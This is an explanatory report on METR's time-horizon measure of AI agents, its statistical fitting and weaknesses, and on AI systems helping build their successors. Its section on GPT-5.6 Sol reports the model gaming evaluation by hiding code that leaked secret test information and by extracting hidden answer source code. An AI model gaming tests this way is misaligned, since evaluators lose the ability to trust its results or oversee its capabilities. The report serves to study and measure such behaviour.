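# AI time horizons that double in months, and AI systems that help build their successors

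## What is a time horizon, and what would it mean for AI to build its successor?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the measure in 2025, and researchers, investors and journalists now use it to judge how fast AI is progressing. The longest horizon on record grew from about two seconds for a 2019 model to many hours in 2026. Meanwhile, the companies that build the leading models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, began using them to help develop the next ones by writing code, running experiments and fixing faults. If AI did all of this work, a system would design and train its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

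### Why task length replaced test scores

Both trends concern agents. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps to finish a task. It might read files, write code, run it, look at the error message and try again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, treats an agent as a model plus a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it.

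Researchers used to track AI progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a percentage score, which cannot rise above 100%. SWE-bench, a standard programming test, gives a model a real code base and a real bug report and checks whether its fix passes the project's own tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to saturation, meaning the best models nearly always pass, within two years. Someone then writes a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that this makes it impossible to draw a long-term trend line. Test authors also tend to choose questions because current models fail them, which skews comparisons with people.

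Human working time puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes. Rewriting part of a trading simulator for graphics chips so that it runs some thirty times faster takes an expert eight hours. Agents attempt the same tasks, and an agent's time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to the results predicts a 50 percent success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks of the same human length vary widely in how hard they are for models, so human time is only a rough measure of difficulty. They trust the slope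 of the trend in horizons more than the horizon of any one model.

### What a 12-hour horizon describes

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. That is how long a person would spend on the tasks, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and look fewer things up. The two times are easy to confuse, and Anthropic itself presents METR's result for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as an ability to "work for" at least 16 hours.

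An agent can also run for a long time on short tasks. If it solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could have divided the problems among themselves. For METR, a long task is a single piece of work whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another fault.

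The 12-hour figure is based on how long tasks take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. A colleague who knows the code base would often need less time. A manager also can't necessarily hand over every job shorter than 12 hours. One of the paper's main authors writes in a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026) that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

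### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a neural network, a program with billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Engineers first gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to use. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text trillions of times, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. This takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Engineers choose the network's size and the length of the run in advance, then monitor the error and step in if it jumps or hardware fails.

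A model that has only been pretrained predicts text well but does tasks poorly. Much of its ability to do tasks comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. People design the tasks and the graders, and they look for cases where the model got a high score by a trick. The method works best on verifiable tasks, those whose success a program can check quickly, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. METR's test tasks are also verifiable. Since developers can train models on anything a program can grade, METR concedes that it is hard to build such a test without overestimating how well models do in real work.

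Alongside the large training runs, researchers look for better methods. They try a change, such as a new mix of training data, on a small model, compare the result with the old recipe, and repeat the trial at a larger scale if the gain looks real. Computing power is scarce, so they have to choose which ideas to test, and they also have to judge which results to believe. Evaluation means running benchmarks and safety tests on finished and half-finished models, reading what the models did, and deciding whether to release them. All of this work depends on infrastructure engineers, who keep the clusters of chips working and in use and keep released models running for customers.

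In practice these stages overlap. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and development. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rejects sorting them by stage of training, partly because a task such as writing code for experiments occurs in several stages. Anthropic divides the work more coarsely into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and picking the next idea). The company says the large gap that remains between Claude and skilled people is in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

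### Four degrees of AI involvement

When a training job keeps crashing, an engineer using AI as an assistant pastes the error message into a chatbot, reads a list of likely causes and fixes the problem. An engineer who delegates tasks plans the search for the cause and gives parts of it to an agent, such as writing a script that reruns the job with one setting changed at a time. The engineer then combines the findings.

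In work that AI leads, the engineer states the problem and supervises. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days. The anecdote is the company's own, and the company chose it to show the model at its best.

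Full recursive self-improvement would remove the engineer, and not from this repair alone. AI systems would notice the fault, decide that it was worth fixing and fix it, and they would do the same for every other job that goes into a successor, including the choice of what to research.

Epoch AI's list rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Assistance corresponds to 2, delegation under close direction to 3 and AI-led work to 4. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic has adopted the scale for reports on its own research. As of August 2026 it placed 26 percent of that work at level 4 and none at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The ratings can mislead if read as a countdown to recursive self-improvement, because each covers one task and recursive self-improvement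 is a property of the whole process. A company could reach level 5 on all but one of the sixty-odd tasks and still need a person to do the last.

The idea of full self-improvement is much older than the technology. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* cites Alan Turing as an early contributor, in 1951. The classic statement came in 1965 from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last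 invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion depends heavily on his definition, which assumes a machine that is already better than everyone at everything. Current versions of the argument start by assuming only that AI systems are good at AI research, and Epoch AI notes that an explosion could begin well before they do all of it. Good also didn't address how much effort each round of improvement would take. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, better designers may only keep progress going at its old pace.

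### Measuring a company's pace

A claim that progress has sped up needs a measure of progress that runs across many years and models. Time horizons are one, but they depend on paying people to do long tasks. A capability index gets by without human timings. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, and Anthropic computes a version of its own, the AECI. The ECI rests on a simple statistical model:

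score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ( *a*<sub>b</sub> × (*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>) )

Here *C*<sub>m</sub> is the ability of the model, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a*<sub>b</sub> is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The abilities and difficulties are the values that best reproduce a large table of known scores. Not every model needs a score on every benchmark. A model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one links them on the same scale, so the scale continues after the old one saturates. The approach comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Kwa and colleagues drew on the same theory for time horizons, but based the difficulty of a task on how long it takes humans instead of on the models' results.

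The index can be used to compare rates of progress, but its points have no natural unit, and a model with twice the points is not twice as capable. A company's acceleration factor is its current pace of capability progress divided by its pace in an earlier reference period. If its models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, the factor is 2.

Uplift, which is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it, can differ widely from the increase in the pace of AI progress. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, while staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports. Both figures are uncertain.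 METR regarded the staff estimates as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the twofold pace, so outsiders cannot reproduce that estimate.

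The two figures would not contradict each other even if both were exact, because they use different baselines. The employees compared themselves with people who have no AI, while METR's reference period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had AI tools.

Faster workers also do not speed up everything that a company's progress depends on. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if AI sped up 55 percent of a project twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, the project would finish about twice as fast. Even if that 55 percent took no time at all, the project would finish only about 2.2 times as fast. The 55 percent is an invented figure, but a similar pattern has appeared at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude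 was writing most of the code.

### Why the two trends belong together

Some of METR's test tasks are close to the daily work of an AI company. An agent that can write the 56-minute data script can do a chore for a researcher. One that can do the eight-hour rewrite for graphics chips can use the same skill on training code, which makes experiments cheaper. As horizons lengthen, agents can take over larger pieces of research. If that research yields better models sooner, horizons lengthen faster, and the stronger agents can then contribute to the next round of research. Chris Painter, METR's president, considers the full automation of AI research the most likely route to an intelligence explosion. He told a reporter, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that 2026 was the first year in which such automation felt possible within the year.

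Each link in that loop could be weaker than it looks. METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation: an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more human labour to fix. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve other people. Epoch AI similarly argues that training a small model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. The link from more research to better models depends on computing power and on how many good ideas remain to be found.

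Tracking only one of these trends therefore wouldn't show whether AI is speeding up its own development. Horizons could keep doubling while research barely sped up, or a company could hand most of its research to AI without its models improving any faster. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast how automated AI research will develop. It also notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on the information companies choose to release.

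## How is a time horizon measured?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues set out METR's procedure for computing a time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. It has since enlarged the set of tasks and corrected an error in the fitting, but it still follows these steps.

### Tasks, timings and runs

The tasks come from three collections. METR wrote the shortest ones, which it calls Software Atomic Actions, so that it could measure models from before 2023. Each is a single step, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and takes a person between one and 30 seconds. HCAST supplies most of the others, which take from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench adds a few open-ended problems in machine-learning research. In one, the agent receives a language model with scrambled internal data and has to recover as much of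 the model's performance as possible.

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and has 228 tasks: 66 atomic actions, 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. METR added 73 HCAST tasks to the original 170, removed 15 old ones and revised 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a loophole that agents could exploit.

Software scores every attempt, and METR converts each score to a pass or a fail. On tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is the target that METR gave its human testers. On RE-Bench tasks, testers instead had eight hours to do as well as they could, so METR rates each task at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

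Contractors did most of the timed work. They used the same computing environment as the agents while software recorded their screens. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other testers' times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times on a task tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did. According to METR, using the ordinary average would make the estimated task lengths about 25 percent longer.

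An agent gets the same instructions as the people and works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or amount of text. METR did this eight times per task in the original paper and does it six times according to its current description of the procedure. Software and staff then flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers decide how to score them.

### Fitting the curve

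For each agent, METR looks for the curve that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. The curve has the form

*p* = σ( *β* × (log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*) )

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *p* is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, and σ is again the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). The fit yields two numbers for each agent, *h* and *β*. The 50 percent horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* = σ(0) = one half. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, an increase from one minute to two counts as the same step as an increase from eight hours to sixteen.

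METR groups close variants of a task, such as making crosswords of different sizes, into families. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, METR redraws families, tasks and runs at random thousands of times and refits the curve each time. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval.

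Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The two lengths differ by a factor of 10.7, or 3.4 doublings. An 80 percent chance means odds of four to one, and σ(*x*) reaches 0.8 when *x* is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The slope *β* is therefore 1.39 / 3.4, or about 0.4 per doubling. The formula then gives the model's predicted success at any length:

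| Time the task takes a person | Multiple of the 50% horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | about 1/11 | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 1/4 | 69% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 1/2 | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 2 | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 4 | 31% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. On tasks twice as long as its horizon, the model still succeeds about 40 percent of the time. Its reliability also improves only slowly as tasks get shorter.

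### Why the 80 percent horizon is so much shorter

Rearranging the formula gives an 80 percent horizon of *h* × 2<sup>−1.39/*β*</sup>, so the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons depends only on the slope, *β*. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50 percent horizon but its success fell twice as steeply with task length, its 80 percent horizon would be about 88 minutes instead of 27. The models in the original paper had 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

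The slope is shallow largely because a task's length is only loosely related to its difficulty. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results only on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's data. For 83 percent of the pairings of a model with a task, the repeated runs all passed or all failed. The paper calculates that this share would be about 60 percent if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on task length. A 50 percent success rate at a given length thus mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. The rate reaches 80 percent only at lengths short enough that the model can do most of the tasks.

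*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers another explanation. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a human would need for the task, its success rate halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. The 80 percent horizon would then always be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's fit gives less than a third of those 93 minutes, so either the chance of failure isn't constant or the fitted curve understates how well the model does on short tasks.

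There is good evidence for the second possibility. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole curve because the fit has only two adjustable parameters. METR (2026) showed this in a note on its modelling assumptions by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

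The 80 percent figure is therefore not an independent measurement of reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length. A few broken tasks would also ruin the result, because if two percent of the tasks were impossible to pass, every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero.

### The people behind the human times

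The contractors had about five years of professional experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. *Against the METR graph*, a critique in the online AI publication Transformer, objects that METR relies on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The sample is small, since the HCAST timings in the original paper came from 286 successful attempts, fewer than four per measured task.

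To test how much the contractors' unfamiliarity with the work mattered, METR gave them five issues from one of its own code repositories. The people who maintained the code resolved these issues five to 18 times faster. One issue, an error message about a missing file, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. If the same ratio applied to METR's main suite, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours for someone familiar with the work. The real ratio is probably smaller, since METR designed those tasks to need little background knowledge, but five issues are too few to tell.

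Leaving out failed attempts biases the task lengths in the other direction. If only the quickest or best-suited people finish a task, their times understate how long it takes, and the horizons of models that pass it will be too short. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the testers succeeded. METR excluded the failures because many had causes that don't apply to a model, such as boredom. Its payment scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or to give up and move on to another task. Kwa and colleagues applied the procedure they use for models to the testers' own results and got a human horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this horizon artificially low for the same reasons.

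### Guessed times and too few long tasks

METR has no usable human timing for 29 percent of the tasks in the current suite and relies on an expert's estimate for each. Measured times are scarcest among the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have them.

Some of the estimates are wrong. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR compared estimates with measured times where it had both, and concluded that four in five estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A single person's timing falls within a factor of about three equally often.

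These errors probably make the longest tasks in the suite look longer than they are, because a task that really takes eight hours is more likely to be among the longest if someone guessed 20. To estimate the effect, METR added random errors to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a data set with no errors. This suggested that the 50 percent horizons of the most capable models should be about 30 percent lower, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent.

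There would be too few tasks even if every task were timed perfectly. In March 2025, for example, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model passed about 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours long but none between two and four hours, and that these failures pulled the fitted curve below 50 percent at one hour. The range from one to four hours contained only 14 tasks.

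By early 2026 the shortage had moved to the longest tasks. No task in the suite exceeds 30 hours, so when a model passes many of the longest ones, there is little data to determine the upper part of its curve. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports a confidence interval of five to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to eight or 20 hours.

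METR found a similar sensitivity when it left out the 34 publicly available tasks, which a developer could have trained on. For most models the 50 percent horizon changed by 5 to 10 percent, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the RE-Bench tasks, on which the model had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

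METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours with this suite as unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month away from their jobs to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update on public models (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), still described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

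### The March 2026 correction and other ways to fit the data

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its fitting code. The code used regularization, a common statistical method that discourages extreme values, to penalize steep slopes. The penalty was strong enough to make every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a capable model's horizon, so a flatter curve through its high success rates falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, which made the estimated horizon too long. For weak models, the error made the estimated horizon too short.

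The correction cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12. The figures for Opus 4.5 in the worked example predate the correction, so its true slope is probably a little steeper than 0.4.

METR tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length, including curves with a different shape, a cap below 100 percent on the probability of success, and simple rolling averages. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. To compare the methods, METR hid one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the hidden results. The method that gives every model's curve the same slope did best, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

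Most of these adjustments shorten the 50 percent horizon, which suggests METR's recent values are somewhat high. The adjustments' effects overlap, so they can't be added together. With only private tasks and a correction for errors in task length, METR's standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. That is less than half the published value but still within the published interval.

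Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They refitted METR's results for 26 models with a flexible curve in place of the straight line. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from three to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Their versions predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line on all twelve scores they used, and most of the gain came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

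The finding barely changes the value for a model with a 12-hour horizon, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks that take people weeks. If it flattens again there, horizons would jump with little real improvement.

### When the model cheats

Besides the tasks and the statistics, a model's behaviour can make its time horizon hard to measure, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In its report on the model, METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In a trial submission, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to score it. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Reviewers detected more cheating than in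 any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software.

METR calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have passed those tasks honestly, which the runs don't show. This rule puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do and produces a figure nine times longer than the longest task in the suite. Discarding them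 removes all the data for several long tasks that would have put an upper limit on the estimate, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR believes that the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three numbers.

METR still had to judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, and relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. Because this judgement relied partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend continued.

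## How fast are time horizons lengthening?

The longest 50 percent time horizon in METR's record rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months on average. Published doubling times range from about three to eight months, depending on which models, tasks and years are included.

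### The record since GPT-4

The table separates METR's figures into three groups that can't be compared directly with one another: those from its original suite, those from Time Horizon 1.1 before the March 2026 correction to the fitting code, and those from the same suite after the correction. All values are 50 percent horizons, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses where available.

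| Model | Released | Original suite | Suite 1.1, before correction | Suite 1.1, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | about 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | about 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) | – |
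| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | – | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 14.5 h | 12 h (5–66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | – | at least 16 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | – | – | 11.3 h (5–40 h) |

The values marked "about" come from Lee, who rounded them in April 2026. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol counts the model's cheating as failure, and METR doesn't consider the figure robust.

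When METR moved to the new suite, its estimate of GPT-4's horizon fell by 35 percent and its estimate of GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals. The additional long tasks also helped lower the intervals' upper limits, which for Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours to 12. METR had already suspected that the 21-hour figure was noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

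The record also has gaps. After its update of 8 May 2026, METR still listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It warns that its chart is not a complete list of the most capable models, because each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks and its staff skip some releases.

At 80 percent success, progress looked less dramatic for a time. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 percent, but its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of four hours. METR considers the long-run trends at 50 and 80 percent very similar.

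Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee. The essay also cites agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. The measured horizon may understate what agents can do on work like this, even though most statistical corrections would lower it.

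### Why the doubling time depends on the starting date

To estimate a doubling time, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log<sub>2</sub> *h* = *a* + *d*/*T*

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date counted in days, *a* sets the height of the line and *T* is the doubling time. If growth had always been equally fast, *T* would be about the same whatever the starting year. In METR's January 2026 figures, which predate the correction, it gets shorter with each later start:

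| Models released since | Original suite | Suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A line fitted to data from 2019 onward averages the slow early years with the fast recent ones. A line fitted from 2024 onward describes the recent pace better but uses far fewer models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the suite 1.1 fit from 2019, so that figure is only partly new.

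Part of the recent speed-up in this table comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones because it chose tasks without rigid criteria. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give, whereas the two suites have most of their tasks in common.

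The March correction matters less here. It cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling. Over two years with about eight doublings, that loss lengthens the doubling time by only about four percent.

Doubling-time estimates for short periods can change quickly as new models are released. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. Five months later, with several more models included, METR's trend line from 2024 onwards gave 109 days on the same original task suite.

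The pace is still easier to establish than the horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, treating human task times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

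The formula explains the contrast. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon doubles, which raises *a* by one and leaves *T* unchanged. An error in task lengths changes the doubling time only if it is proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. For example, if each tenfold increase in METR's task lengths were really an eightfold increase, a doubling time of 89 days would become 99 days.

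ErnestScribbler names one such error that the published data can't rule out. METR may have timed more skilled people on its harder tasks. Their times would then be shorter than a typical professional's, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

### What METR added in November 2026

Suite 1.1 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR needed longer tasks to find out whether the trend had continued. On 20 November 2026 it published results from a new suite, TH2. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) across the old and new suites, somewhat longer than the 89 days in the January table. The difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks, the models and the fitting code had all changed in between.

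The longer tasks can reveal failures that the old suite couldn't, but their lengths are harder to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes them as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original tasks. Estimates were already the weak point of the long tasks in suite 1.1. If they have become less accurate as tasks get longer, the error could affect the doubling time as well as the horizons.

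METR also tested work in which success is harder to define and feedback is slow. In one task, close to part of METR's own job, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. Automatically running the code can't show whether an evaluation measures something worth knowing. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one its researchers would use, but they conflict if the bar was usefulness itself. Either way, models had improved within a year but had not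 shown that they could replace the people who design METR's tests.

METR had used both kinds of task in September. Its summary of pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 lists five tasks, which it ran over ten business days (METR, 2026). One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a target score as quickly as possible. Another used a data set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before publication, and METR approved the final text.

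The 3.6-month doubling time covers software and research tasks with a checkable result. No comparable figure exists for the judgment tasks, so nobody knows how fast models are improving at choosing what to research. Two verbal ratings a year apart show only the direction of change, and there is no agreed way to measure a mediocre research idea in human hours. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tests and said that the models' shortcomings on them didn't surprise him.

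### Other evidence on the pace

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By early 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded both trends. Over a year, the horizon grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

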